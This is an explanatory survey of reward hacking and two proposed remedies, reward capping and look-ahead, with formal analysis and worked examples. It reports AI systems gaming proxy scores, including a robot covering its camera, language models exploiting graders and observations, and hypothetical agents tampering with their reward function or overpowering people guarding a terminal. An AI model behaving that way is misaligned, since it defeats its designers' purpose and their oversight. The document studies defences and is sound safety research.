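# Reward capping and look-ahead as mitigations for reward hacking

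## How optimising a proxy goes wrong, and the two remedies

Reward hacking occurs when a system that works towards a score finds a way to raise it that fails to serve its designers' purpose, or even sets that purpose back. Researchers know the problem best from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical feedback. It also arises when a language model revises its own work to raise its score from an automatic grader. Two of the proposed defences are to limit how much reward the system can collect, and to have it predict and judge the consequences of its actions before it acts. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) included both in a list of remedies when most work on the subject was still theoretical.

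### The cleaning robot

The same paper supplies the standard example, a fictional robot that cleans up messes in an office. The robot is the agent. At each step it is in some state (where it stands, what is on the floor), takes an action, and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses actions. Its return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, such as one working shift, with later rewards often counting for less. If the rewards are r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. The value of a policy, written J, is its average return. Training aims to find policies with higher value.

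The designers of a cleaning robot want a clean office. They cannot reward the robot for that directly, because its camera shows only part of the office, and imperfectly. So they reward it for something the camera can detect, say with one point for every step at which no mess is in view. The clean office is the true reward and the points are the proxy reward. Ordinarily the two rise together. But the robot can also earn points by covering its camera, which takes less effort than cleaning.

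Changing the score tends to replace one fault with another. A robot rewarded for each mess it cleans up can make messes in order to clean them. If the designers notice that a hard-working robot uses a lot of bleach and reward it for each litre used, it can pour the bleach down the drain. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Amodei and colleagues argue that such cases share general causes, such as goals the agent can only partly observe, and that blaming each designer for a badly chosen score overlooks those causes.

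### A definition, and how strict it is

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. A proxy and a true reward are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that moving from π to π′ raises the value under the proxy and lowers it under the true reward:

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

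Their own example is also a cleaning robot, this time in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each clean room is truly worth 1. If the owner rewards only the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the first plan is truly worth 1 and the second 2. If the owner rewards the attic and the bedroom but forgets the kitchen, no such reversal exists. Small differences in the true values can determine whether a proxy is hackable. A proxy that counts every room as 1 is safe when the attic, bedroom and kitchen are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the proxy is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning the kitchen, which is worth more than both together.

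Over the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose at random), two reward functions can avoid being hackable only if one of them is constant, and a constant reward gives no guidance. However, the definition is strict, because it counts two reward functions as hackable if a bad pair of policies exists anywhere, even if training would never move from one to the other. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this strictness weakens the practical conclusion. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) interprets the result to mean that preventing hacking requires either a restricted set of policies or some control over the optimisation.

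During training, the usual warning sign of reward hacking is a proxy score that rises while an independent measure of the task falls. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that this sign does not catch every case. An exploit may be present from the start, or may raise the score without changing the quality of the work. Errors in the proxy do damage when they change how it ranks behaviours. If the proxy equals the true reward plus a constant, every score is wrong but the ranking is correct, so the error cannot be exploited. This distinction matters for any remedy that acts on the size of the reward.

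### Exploiting a score and tampering with it

The robot that spills coffee and wipes it up again exploits a flaw in what its designers chose to reward. Its sensors are accurate, and its points are added up as specified. Reward tampering is a narrower form of reward hacking, in which the agent interferes with the process that produces the reward. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, classify it by what the agent tampers with.

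An agent can tamper with the reward function, the software that turns information about the world into a number. One hypothetical agent receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and works out how to send itself an update that always awards the maximum. The older word for this is wireheading, after experiments in which rats pressed a button to stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains and forgot to eat. An agent can instead corrupt the function's inputs. For example, a self-driving car might discover a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and stop driving.

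The robot with its eyes closed seems to belong in the same category as the car, but the boundary between exploiting a reward function and tampering with it is not sharp. Everitt and colleagues define input tampering as changing the relation between the facts that matter and what the reward function observes, beyond the range the designers intended. Turning the head is normally within that range, so a robot that parks itself facing a blank wall has only exploited its score, while one that covers its lens has tampered, even though the office is equally dirty in both cases. Skalse and colleagues also call the distinction "somewhat imprecise", because a reward function could in principle penalise every form of tampering if the description of the state recorded its effects. The distinction is still useful because some remedies act only on tampering. Everitt and colleagues say of their own solutions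 that an agent with no reason to interfere with its reward function can still pursue a badly written one.

Language models can also appear to exploit their observations instead of doing the task. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested four models on a text version of a grid where the task is to water tomatoes and a bucket makes every tomato look watered. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini averaged 13.26 points of visible reward but only 3.41 points of the hidden reward that tracks real watering. This gap is consistent with the model exploiting its observations, though far from fully, since the visible reward could have reached about 55. The prompts did not tell the models what the goal was. Another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, scored 5.01 on both measures.

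### Two kinds of feedback loop

Some objectives contain a part that reinforces itself. Amodei and colleagues cite an advertising system that prints popular adverts in larger type, which makes them more popular. They treat this feedback as a special case of Goodhart's law, in which the measure stops tracking its purpose because it amplifies itself.

"Feedback loop" also describes running a system so that its results become its next input. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which tests agents on machine-learning tasks, is a typical example. The agent edits a code file, submits it to a fixed evaluator, reads the score, logs the attempt and repeats the process until time runs out. The model's weights do not change during the run, so whatever the agent learns about the evaluator is held in the log and in the text it has already read.

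Reward hacking can happen without further training. *COBALT* (2026), a study of code generation over several turns, calls it in-context reward hacking when a model exploits faulty feedback during use. A survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), describes how, when one model writes and another grades over repeated rounds, the grade can keep rising while the writing gets worse. In *SpecBench* (2026), which measures reward hacking in coding agents, the gap between success on the proxy task and success on the real one grew from 26.4% at step 10 to 57.8% at step 100. This growth is consistent with a fault that compounds through the feedback loop, but it does not isolate the loop as the cause, because an agent with more steps also has more chances to find an exploit.

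The damage from an exploit also depends on what the loop stores. An exploit found in one conversation may spoil only one answer, but if the system writes it into instructions that it reuses, the damage spreads to later tasks. Wahi reports a production case in which an automatic prompt revision raised a grader's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0%, mainly by adopting vocabulary that the grader rewarded, while the system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

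### Capping and look-ahead as first proposed

Amodei and colleagues' 2016 list has ten approaches to reward hacking, which they present as preliminary. Four aim to make the reward harder to game, by making the reward function an agent that searches for false high scores, training against deliberately misleading inputs, combining several rewards, or training the reward function in advance and then freezing it. Three change what the agent can access or what it optimises for, by hiding how its reward arises, making it indifferent to certain variables, or isolating it from the reward signal through careful engineering. Another is to plant weaknesses, called trip wires, that raise an alarm when the agent exploits them. The remaining two are reward capping and "model lookahead".

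Capping means setting a maximum on the reward. It guards against strategies that have a small chance of earning an enormous reward. Suppose the robot earns 100 points a shift for cleaning properly, but a bug in the scoring software would give it ten million points, and one in 10,000 attempts to trigger the bug succeeds. Trying to trigger the bug is then worth 1,000 points on average, ten times the reward for cleaning. If the reward is capped at 100 points a shift, trying is worth only 0.01 points on average.

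Amodei and colleagues attach two caveats. A cap cannot stop the robot from closing its eyes, because that strategy yields the ordinary reward for a clean view at every step and may never reach the cap. The designer may also have to cap the total reward, not just the reward per timestep. They give no example of the second point, but the robot that makes its own messes is one. Each spill it wipes up earns a modest reward that stays under a per-step cap, but these rewards add up for as long as the shift lasts. Under a total cap, further spills earn nothing once the robot has reached the limit.

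Later work often replaces the hard ceiling with a saturating reward, which rises more and more slowly towards a fixed maximum. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) survey such methods for language models in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. They conclude that reshaping the reward cannot withstand very aggressive optimisation by itself, and recommend also limiting how far the policy may drift from a trusted starting point.

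An agent with look-ahead scores its plans before acting on them. It has a world model, a component that predicts what state will follow from an action. It runs candidate sequences of actions through this model and picks the one whose predicted states score best. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues suggested basing the reward on those anticipated states instead of the present one. For example, a robot might be able to overwrite its own scoring software. After the overwrite, the designers can no longer discourage it, because the new software can award any score. Before the overwrite, the old software still sets the reward and can give the plan a negative score. Amodei and colleagues compare this to a person who would probably enjoy an addictive drug once they took it, but does not want to become an addict.

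They claim only that look-ahead could help "in some setups" to stop an agent from replacing its reward function. They credit similar ideas to Bill Hibbard in 2012 and to Tom Everitt and colleagues in 2016. Everitt and colleagues later traced the central idea, judging predicted futures by the current reward function (current-reward evaluation), to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 2007. Look-ahead removes the robot's incentive to close its eyes if the robot scores the predicted state of the floor. If it scores the predicted camera image instead, closing its eyes still works, because a black image shows no mess.

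### Why the two belong together

Amodei and colleagues expected that some of their ten approaches might work better in combination, but they did not propose capping and look-ahead as a pair. The case for combining them is that a cap limits how much reward the agent can get from a fault, while look-ahead changes which futures it chooses. A cap does not prevent an easy, reliable exploit that yields less than the cap, but a planner might reject that exploit if it can predict the result and score it correctly. Look-ahead relies on a world model and a scoring rule that both contain errors, and a planner that compares many futures will tend to favour those where an error inflates the score. A cap limits that inflation. Neither remedy helps when the exploit yields a modest reward and the scoring rule rates the predicted outcome highly, as with the robot rewarded for each litre of bleach it uses.

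The evidence on these claims runs from the most general to the most realistic. With formal arguments, researchers can specify exactly which incentive a remedy removes and under what assumptions. Next are experiments in small simulated worlds, where the experimenter can compare the proxy with the true reward. In language model training, the true reward can't be observed directly, so researchers use independent tests or expert reviewers as imperfect substitutes. Agents that act in a loop add consequences that carry over from one step to the next. Systems in use come last. They matter most in practice, but outsiders can seldom run them with and without the remedy to measure its effect.

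## What a cap on reward can and cannot prevent: the formal argument

A cap replaces a score with a function of that score. The function can shrink large rewards, but it uses no other information about what the system did, so two plans with the same score before capping also have the same score afterwards. The strengths and weaknesses of caps follow from this and from which quantity the designer limits.

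### Forms of cap

A per-step cap limits the reward r at each step to a ceiling c, so the agent receives min(r, c). With a ceiling of 20, a reward of 1,000,000 becomes 20, and a reward of 10 stays at 10. A total cap limits the return G of a whole episode in the same way, to min(G, c).

A saturating reward can use the curve c(1 − e^(−G/c)), where G is the return and c is the ceiling. With c = 20, a return of 10 becomes 7.9, a return of 100 becomes 19.9 and a return of 1,000,000 becomes almost exactly 20. Unlike a hard cap, the curve compresses ordinary rewards as well as large ones. It also never becomes completely flat, so a larger guaranteed return always counts for slightly more than a smaller one, whereas a hard cap treats all returns above the ceiling as equal.

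### Three worked cases

Caps work best against exploits that rarely succeed but yield a very large reward when they do, like the scoring bug described earlier. If honest work always yields a reward of 10, and an exploit yields 1,000,000 with probability 1/10,000 and otherwise nothing, a cap of 20 cuts the exploit's average reward per attempt from 100 to 0.002 and leaves the reward for honest work at 10.

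The designer does not have to choose the cap carefully here, because honest work has the higher expected reward under any cap below 100,000. In general, if honest work yields a reward of h and the exploit succeeds with probability p, honest work has the higher expected reward whenever the cap c is below h/p. The range of caps that work shrinks as the exploit becomes more reliable. For a bug that works half the time, the cap has to be below 20.

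This calculation assumes that a successful exploit yields reward only once. If the exploit permanently corrupts the score, a per-step cap of 20 still lets the agent collect 20 at every later step. An agent that keeps trying until the bug works will then earn more on average than an honest agent in any episode longer than about 16,000 steps. Capping the total reward at what an honest agent would earn over the whole episode removes that advantage.

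The robot that covers its camera is a harder case. Suppose cleaning earns 10 points, minus 2 for effort, while covering the lens earns 10 and takes no effort. Cleaning is then worth 8 and covering the lens 10. A cap of 10 or more has no effect. A lower cap reduces both rewards equally. With a cap of 6, for example, cleaning is worth 4 and covering the lens 6. If the designer subtracts the effort before applying the cap, a cap of 8 produces a tie, but no cap makes cleaning worth more.

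When small rewards can add up, the cap should apply to the total. Suppose an agent can either loop on an action that earns 1 point a step for 1,000 steps, or finish its task and receive 50 points once. A per-step cap of 1 makes matters worse, because the loop still earns 1,000 points while finishing now earns only 1. Applying a saturating curve with a ceiling of 50 to the total still leaves the loop ahead, with about 50 points to 31.6 for finishing. A hard cap of 50 on the total gives both plans 50 points.

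Discounting can break the tie. If each reward counts for 1% less with every step of delay, 50 one-point rewards are worth 39.5, so finishing is better as long as the agent can do it within 23 steps. The designer also has to know the reward for finishing, because with a cap of 60 and without discounting, the loop earns 60 and going straight to the finish earns 50.

Even a well-chosen cap on total reward leaves the agent without guidance once it reaches the cap. A cleaning robot that has collected its full reward by noon gains nothing by making a spill in the afternoon or wiping one up.

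### The advertising loop

A cap can also act on a feedback loop. For their example of popular adverts shown in larger type, Amodei and colleagues cite *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012), which analyses the engine that places adverts in Microsoft's Bing search results. The engine multiplies each advertiser's bid by an estimated probability that users will click, and ranks the adverts by the result. Users are more likely to notice adverts in prominent positions, and their clicks become training data for the next estimates. Advertisers adjust their bids to the results they get, and users who see too many irrelevant adverts learn to ignore them.

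A simplified loop shows what a limit does. Two equally good adverts start with 55% and 45% of the clicks, a ratio of 1.22 to 1 that arose by chance. Each round of placement and clicking squares the ratio. The table gives the leading advert's share of clicks under this rule, under the same rule with the ratio limited to 1.5, and under a rule that takes the square root of the ratio instead.

| Rule | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
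|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square the ratio | 55 | 60 | 69 | 83 | 96 |
| Square it, up to a limit of 1.5 | 55 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Take its square root | 55 | 53 | 51 | 51 | 50 |

The limit stops the growth, but the undeserved lead remains and ends up larger than it was at the start. A limit of 1 would remove the lead but also prevent a better advert from ever getting ahead.

Taking the square root instead weakens each result's effect on the next. If one advert is better, and its quality multiplies the ratio by 1.1 in every round, the damped ratio settles at 1.21 whatever its starting value, so the final lead depends on quality rather than early luck.

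Bottou and colleagues describe a comparable control in Bing's engine, which raised the estimated click probability to a power below 1. This reduces the estimate's influence on the ranking relative to the bids. The exponent was meant to allow for uncertainty in the estimates, but it also weakens the link through which popularity reinforces itself. To tune it, they varied it at random and collected data from 12 million result pages over four weeks. They also limited the average number of adverts in the most prominent position, and maximised the estimated value to advertisers instead of Microsoft's revenue, which would have been easy to raise at the expense of users and advertisers.

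### When the danger lies in the tail of the score

The rare jackpot is an instance of a more general problem with extreme scores. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, analysed it for language models that developers train on human preferences. In this kind of training, a reward model scores the answers, and developers usually subtract a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from a trusted base policy. The policy π maximises

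E[U] − β · KL(π‖π₀),

where U is the proxy reward, π₀ is the base policy and β sets the size of the charge. The KL divergence between two distributions P and Q is the sum of P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)) over all outcomes x. It is zero when the distributions are identical and grows when P makes likely what Q makes rare.

Kwa and colleagues write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is an error. Whether the KL penalty is enough depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. An error is heavy-tailed if its chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential curve as x grows. They prove that if the proxy is heavy-tailed, some policy has an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

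Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³. A policy could copy the base policy except that once in every 100 answers it produces one with an error above 1,000. This adds at least 10 points to the average score at a divergence of about 0.15. If the policy instead produces an error above 1,000,000 once in every 100,000 answers, the average again rises by at least 10 points, but the divergence is only 0.0003. With a light-tailed error, where the chance of an error above t is e^(−t), both changes produce a divergence of about 10.

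If the true value is light-tailed, the proxy reward can rise without limit while the true value stays no better than the base policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. They add that such a policy is only one of many that score well, and that actual training might not find it.

They also point out that a bounded reward prevents it. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, implies that if every score lies between 0 and 20, a policy at a divergence of 0.0003 cannot raise its average by more than about 0.25 points. But the ceiling has to be close to the range of ordinary scores. A model that can produce only finitely many texts already has a highest possible score, and a ceiling of a billion would not solve the problem.

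The cap must also apply to each score before averaging. Kwa and colleagues consider a system that applies a bounded function to the average reward and still subtracts a KL penalty. A few enormous scores can bring that average near the ceiling with almost no divergence from the base policy, so all near-optimal policies have about the same true value as the base policy. Limiting the divergence directly is not a reliable substitute for capping each score. They imagine a system that can adjust the quality of its honest answers, how often it exploits the score, and how extreme each exploit is. With the divergence fixed, making the exploits more extreme can increase reward more than maintaining quality does. A cap on each answer's score prevents the system from gaining reward this way.

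The conclusion is much more favourable when errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty then raises the true value without limit, provided that the error is independent of the true value and the true value has no upper limit. A cap gives up some of this benefit, because a good answer and an excellent one receive the same reward if both score above the cap. The case for capping therefore depends on how heavy-tailed the errors are.

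Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models on random text and on answers from a chat model. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed, but one was ambiguous. They also searched for text that one of the models would score unusually highly. Using the best result in 1% of answers would have raised the average score by less than 0.03 points, at a divergence of 13.35. But they expect real errors to depend on the true value, so the favourable theorem may not apply, and they warn that future reward models could have heavier tails.

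### Staying near a base policy

Other measures of distance deal better with rare exploits. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy as a score that correlates positively with the true reward over the situations a base policy encounters. This definition reflects how designers choose scores. In traffic control, for instance, average speed seems a reasonable substitute for short journeys because the two go together when people drive normally. The paper defines reward hacking as optimising the proxy in a way that produces a lower true reward than the base policy achieves.

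This definition is less strict than Skalse and colleagues' because it allows the proxy to be wildly wrong in situations that the base policy rarely or never reaches. It also suggests a remedy, which is to charge the new policy for spending its time differently. Laidlaw and colleagues compare occupancy measures, the shares of time that each policy spends in each combination of state and action. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, give the resulting objective as

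J_proxy(π) − σ√(1 − r²) · √χ²,

where J_proxy is the average proxy reward per step, σ is the standard deviation of the proxy under the base policy, and r is its correlation with the true reward. The chi-squared divergence χ² is found by squaring the new policy's share of time in each situation, dividing by the base policy's share, adding up the results and subtracting 1.

This charge can penalize the robot more for covering its lens than for cleaning, which no cap could do. Suppose that on 49.5% of the base robot's steps the floor in view is clean, and both the proxy and the true reward are 10. On another 49.5% there is a mess, and both are 0. On the remaining 1% the robot covers its lens, so the proxy is 10 and the true reward is 0. The correlation between the two rewards is 0.98. A policy that always covers the lens and one that always keeps the floor clean both score 10 on the proxy, but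 the charge is 9.85 for the first and only 1 for the second.

The protection is incomplete because clean floors and covered lenses earn the same proxy reward, so the best policy under this objective keeps them in the same ratio as the base robot. It covers the lens on about 2% of steps, twice as often as the base robot, although its true reward rises from 4.95 to 9.8. If the base robot had covered its lens on 30% of steps and split the rest evenly, the optimised robot would cover it on 46%. Wahi makes the general point that a small change can concentrate a system's behaviour on an exploit close to its starting point, so distance from that point does not alone determine how vulnerable the system is.

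The choice of divergence matters most for rare exploits. In the heavy-tailed example, making the exploit a thousand times more extreme and a thousand times less frequent cuts the KL divergence from 0.15 to 0.0003 but raises √χ² from about 316 to 10,000. It also matters whether the divergence compares actions or occupancy. Language-model training usually compares action probabilities. By that measure, a robot that covers its lens once and then moves about normally has changed only one action. An occupancy measure also includes the time it then spends with the lens covered. Laidlaw and colleagues report that penalties on occupancy gave a higher true reward than penalties on actions in all their test environments.

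A cap can help a score qualify as a proxy. Suppose the base robot never covers its lens but triggers a million-point bug on one step in 10,000, and that this step has a true reward of zero. The bug dominates the variation in the score, and the correlation with the true reward falls to about −0.01, so Laidlaw and colleagues' guarantee does not apply. A per-step cap of 20 restores the correlation to 0.999. A robot that could trigger the bug at will would still earn 20 a step, against 10 for cleaning, but the penalty for triggering it constantly would also be about 20.

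Liu and colleagues consider the original guarantee weak against the worst true reward consistent with the observed correlation, so they train the policy directly against that worst case. Their formula gives a lower limit on how much the true reward improves over the base policy. For the robot that covered its lens on 1% of steps, the limit is +4.65 points for constant cleaning, where the actual gain is 5.05. For constant covering, the limit is −4.95, exactly the true loss. The guarantee holds only for policies that stay within situations the base policy has visited, so it does not cover a good strategy that is entirely new.

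### Does the unhackability theorem cover a total cap?

Skalse and colleagues' theorem suggests that no change to the score can remove the risk of reward hacking altogether. Over all stochastic policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it is constant or if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, which makes it as good as the true reward.

The proof uses visit counts, the expected number of times a policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. A policy's value is the sum of each reward multiplied by its visit count, so it is linear in those counts. Each reward function therefore has one direction in which value rises fastest. If two functions have different directions, some small change of policy raises one value and lowers the other. Skalse and colleagues show that this holds for any set of policies with room to move in every direction. Restricting the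 agent to policies that nearly maximise the proxy, or to policies that are almost deterministic, does not prevent this.

The theorem applies to a per-step cap. The capped reward is still a function of state and action, so its value is still linear in visit counts.

A cap on total reward is nonlinear. Suppose a robot can earn 1 point for making and wiping up a spill in the morning, and another for doing it again in the afternoon. One policy tosses a coin and does it both times or not at all. Another does it once, tossing a coin to choose between morning and afternoon. Both policies average half a spill in each period, so their average visit counts are equal, and without a cap both average 1 point. Under a total cap of 1, the first policy averages 0.5 points and the second still averages 1. No set of ordinary rewards for these states and actions could reproduce that difference.

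*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that this limitation is widespread. Rewards that depend only on the current situation cannot express most risk-sensitive objectives, which depend on the spread of outcomes as well as their average. A total cap is risk-sensitive because, with a ceiling of 50, it ranks a guaranteed 50 above an even chance of 0 or 120. Skalse and colleagues consider only ordinary rewards in finite environments, so their theorem as stated does not cover a total cap.

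The theorem applies to the capped total if the state also includes the reward collected so far, as long as this running total can take only finitely many values. If the running total is z and the next reward is r, the agent receives min(z + r, c) − min(z, c). With a ceiling of 50 and 45 points already collected, a reward of 10 adds only 5, and later rewards add nothing. Without discounting, these amounts sum to exactly min(G, c). The capped total is therefore an ordinary reward in the enlarged state, and its value is linear in the visit counts for the enlarged states. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) uses a similar device, adding a "stock" to the state so that planning can take account of the whole distribution of returns.

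A total cap can make even a perfect score hackable in the formal sense. If the uncapped score is the true reward, the gamble with equal chances of 0 and 120 is worth 60, which is better than a certain 50. Under a cap of 50, the gamble is worth 25, so the ranking reverses. However, this reversal favors a safe outcome over a gamble, which is often why designers cap the reward. Skalse and colleagues concede that overlooking a good policy with a low score is usually much less worrying than choosing a bad one with a high score. When outcomes are certain, a hard cap cannot reverse a ranking, because it can only turn differences into ties.

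### Can a bounded goal still lead to extreme steps?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the researcher Stuart Armstrong have argued that an agent with a limited goal may still put unlimited effort into achieving it. Suppose a cleaning robot can earn at most 50 points, and an ordinary plan earns them with a probability of 99%, for an expected reward of 49.5. A second plan adds backup robots and locks out anyone who might dirty the floor, which raises the probability to 99.99% and the expected reward to 49.995. If the extra measures carry no penalty, a robot that maximises expected reward will take them. In Bostrom's best-known version, a machine has to make a fixed number of paperclips and keeps checking its count because it can never be completely certain that it has finished.

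The argument holds only if the extra measures carry almost no penalty. In this example, any further precaution can gain at most 0.5 points, so a 1-point penalty for drastic measures would rule them all out. Without a cap, the possible gain could exceed any fixed penalty. A cap therefore makes modest penalties effective, but the designer still has to recognise drastic measures and decide how much to penalise them, which requires another score that could be wrong.

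An alternative is to replace the maximiser with a satisficer, which accepts any plan that is good enough, such as one with an expected reward of at least 45. A satisficer doesn't need to reach 49.995, but it could still choose the drastic plan, which also meets the threshold. Armstrong objects that a satisficer has no reason to avoid becoming a maximiser, since doing so would also be good enough.

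Jessica Taylor's quantilizer specifies how to choose among the acceptable plans. It starts from a base policy, such as a record of how people do the task, and ranks possible actions by the proxy. It then picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to how often the base policy would take each action. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Taylor's work, illustrates the problem with maximizing a proxy through the example of a program that has to make money on the stock market and ignores whether it causes a crash.

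A quantilizer is at most 1/q times as likely as the base policy to take any given action. With q at 1%, a drastic step that the base policy takes once in a million decisions happens at most once in 10,000. A maximiser would take that step every time if it scored even slightly better than any alternative. Expected harm is also at most 1/q times the base policy's, provided the harm is never negative.

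The protection depends on how good the base policy is. Suppose the base policy covers the lens 1% of the time, and covering the lens scores slightly higher than cleaning because it saves effort. A quantilizer with q at 1% then covers the lens every time, and one with q at 10% does so one time in ten. The original limit also holds only if the agent chooses among whole plans. If it applies a fraction of 10% separately to each of ten decisions, the limit on the probability of a particular sequence of actions rises from 10 times its probability under the base policy to ten billion times.

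Kwa and colleagues' results also show when such selection is worthwhile. They analyze a system that keeps only outcomes with a proxy score above some threshold, which they say could model a satisficer that chooses at random among acceptable actions. If the error is independent of the true value and meets conditions slightly stronger than a heavy tail, raising the threshold eventually returns the average true value to its starting level. A very selective quantilizer would then do only as well as its base policy. If the errors are sufficiently light-tailed and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value instead rises without limit as the threshold rises.

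Best-of-n sampling, a simpler form of selection already familiar in language models, draws n answers from a model and returns the one with the highest score. Wahi cites a bound under which the resulting distribution has a KL divergence from the original model of at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.6 with 100 samples. As with the quantilizer, the limit grows as selection becomes stricter, and it does not help against an exploit that the original model often produces.

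Homeostatic goals are a different response to Bostrom and Armstrong. They reward the agent for keeping a quantity x near a target x*, for instance with a reward of −(x − x*)². Exceeding the target is as bad as falling short by the same amount. An agent with a target of 50 points that went round the loop 1,000 times, earning one point each time, would be 950 over and receive a reward of −902,500. This is a stronger deterrent than a total cap, under which the extra rounds add no reward but carry no penalty.

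Penalizing the squared difference between an outcome and its target still leaves an incentive to seek certainty. The expected penalty equals the squared difference between the average outcome and the target, plus the variance of the outcome. An agent whose average is exactly on target can therefore still gain by reducing the variance. A cleaning robot, for example, might lock out the people who bring in dirt. Separate targets for energy use and for interference with people would penalize this, provided that the agent measured both correctly.

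Some satisficing rules create no such incentive, because they do not maximise an expected score. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi, 2026) analyses a learner that chooses repeatedly among options with unknown rewards. The learner values each option at ρ(m − S), where ρ is the share of past trials spent on that option, m is its average reward so far and S is the level that counts as satisfactory. Suppose S is 0.5. An option with an average of 0.6 and 90% of the trials has a value of 0.09, while one with an average of 0.8 and 10% of the trials has a value of 0.03. The learner therefore stays with the first option, despite its lower average.

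The behaviour reverses when no option is good enough. If S is 0.9, the familiar option's value falls to −0.27 and the other's to −0.01, so the learner chooses the option it has tried less. Shinriki and colleagues found that the learner never stops exploring when the level is unattainable. A cleaning robot with a target above what honest work can achieve would likewise tend to keep trying unfamiliar actions, and it might find an exploit among them. In Shinriki and colleagues' simulations, adjusting the level to the evidence reduced the learner's losses. But if the evidence is a hackable score, an exploit that scores higher than honest work could raise the level until only the exploit is good enough.

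## What look-ahead can and cannot prevent: the formal argument

Look-ahead can distinguish between plans that a reward cap cannot. Whether it does so correctly depends on the agent's predictions and on the reward function the agent applies to them.

### Planning step by step

Before every action, an agent with look-ahead proposes several policies or, in a simpler planner, several fixed sequences of actions. It runs each one through its world model, adds up the scores of the predicted states and takes the first action of the best candidate. Then it observes the result and plans again from the new state.

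If the agent's actions can change its reward function, the designer has to decide which version does the scoring. Let Sₖ be the state at step k, and let Θₖ be the setting of the reward function at that step, such as the numbers stored in the scoring software. R(Sₖ; Θₖ) is the reward for that state under that setting. At step t, an agent that plans as far as step m could maximise

E[R(Sₜ₊₁; Θₜ₊₁) + R(Sₜ₊₂; Θₜ₊₂) + … + R(Sₘ; Θₘ)].

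This is the ordinary objective of reinforcement learning. It scores each future state by the reward function that will be in force when the state arrives. Under current-reward evaluation, the agent instead maximises

E[R(Sₜ₊₁; Θₜ) + R(Sₜ₊₂; Θₜ) + … + R(Sₘ; Θₜ)],

which scores every future state by the function the agent holds now.

The second objective needs what Everitt and colleagues call query access, which means the agent can compute the reward for a state without visiting it. An ordinary reinforcement learner sees only the rewards it receives. If it learns to predict those, it will also learn to predict the high rewards that follow tampering. Query access is often feasible because the reward function is usually a computer program. But that program must be able to read the world model's predictions, so the designers may need to train the reward function on the agent's internal representation.

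### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small grid containing one diamond, three rocks and a goal area. At each step the agent receives 1 point for every diamond in the goal area and loses 1 for every rock. Two tiles on the grid control these values, one for diamonds and one for rocks, and stepping on a tile flips its value between 1 and −1. An agent that flips the rock value and then brings all four objects into the goal area receives 4 points a step, compared with 1 for bringing in only the diamond. Under the original values, the four objects would earn −2 a step.

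Suppose instead that the switch makes each rock earn 10 points, and an episode lasts ten steps. The table compares three plans. The agent collects points at every step from delivery onwards, so delivering the diamond at step 4 earns 7 points.

| Plan | Scored by the function in force at each step | Scored by the function held at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver the diamond at step 4 | 7 | 7 |
| Press the switch, deliver the diamond at step 6 | 5 | 5 |
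| Press the switch, deliver a rock at step 5 | 60 | −6 |

The first objective favours pressing the switch and fetching a rock. Under the second, the rock still counts as −1 after the switch has changed, so the detour to the switch only wastes time. The agent can predict that pressing the switch would bring in 60 points, but this prediction doesn't affect its choice because the agent adds up a different quantity.

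Everitt and colleagues make the same argument in general form with causal influence diagrams, in which an arrow runs from each variable to those it affects. An agent can gain by controlling a variable only if the variable lies on a path from one of its actions to its reward. Under the first objective, one path runs from the action to the reward through the state of the grid, and another through the future setting of the reward function. Current-reward evaluation removes the arrow from the future setting to the reward. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter point out in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* that the agent would still benefit if its present setting were more generous, but the agent can no longer influence that setting because it precedes the action.

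Such diagrams show what a capable optimiser stands to gain, but they do not predict what a particular trained system will do, because that also depends on its training data, its algorithm and chance.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) gives a more extreme example, in which a machine makes paperclips and has a terminal where people can enter a new reward function. In one step, the machine can either make 10 paperclips or type in a function that pays 10^10,000 points. If it scores the future by whatever function is then in force, typing scores higher, even if the machine has only a 1% chance of overcoming the people who guard the terminal. If it scores everything by its present function, making paperclips earns 10 in the first step and typing earns 0, and the two choices earn the same afterwards.

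A cap in the reward function would not stop the first machine, because the replacement function does not have to include one. Under current-reward evaluation, the cap applies to every plan the machine evaluates, including plans to remove the cap.

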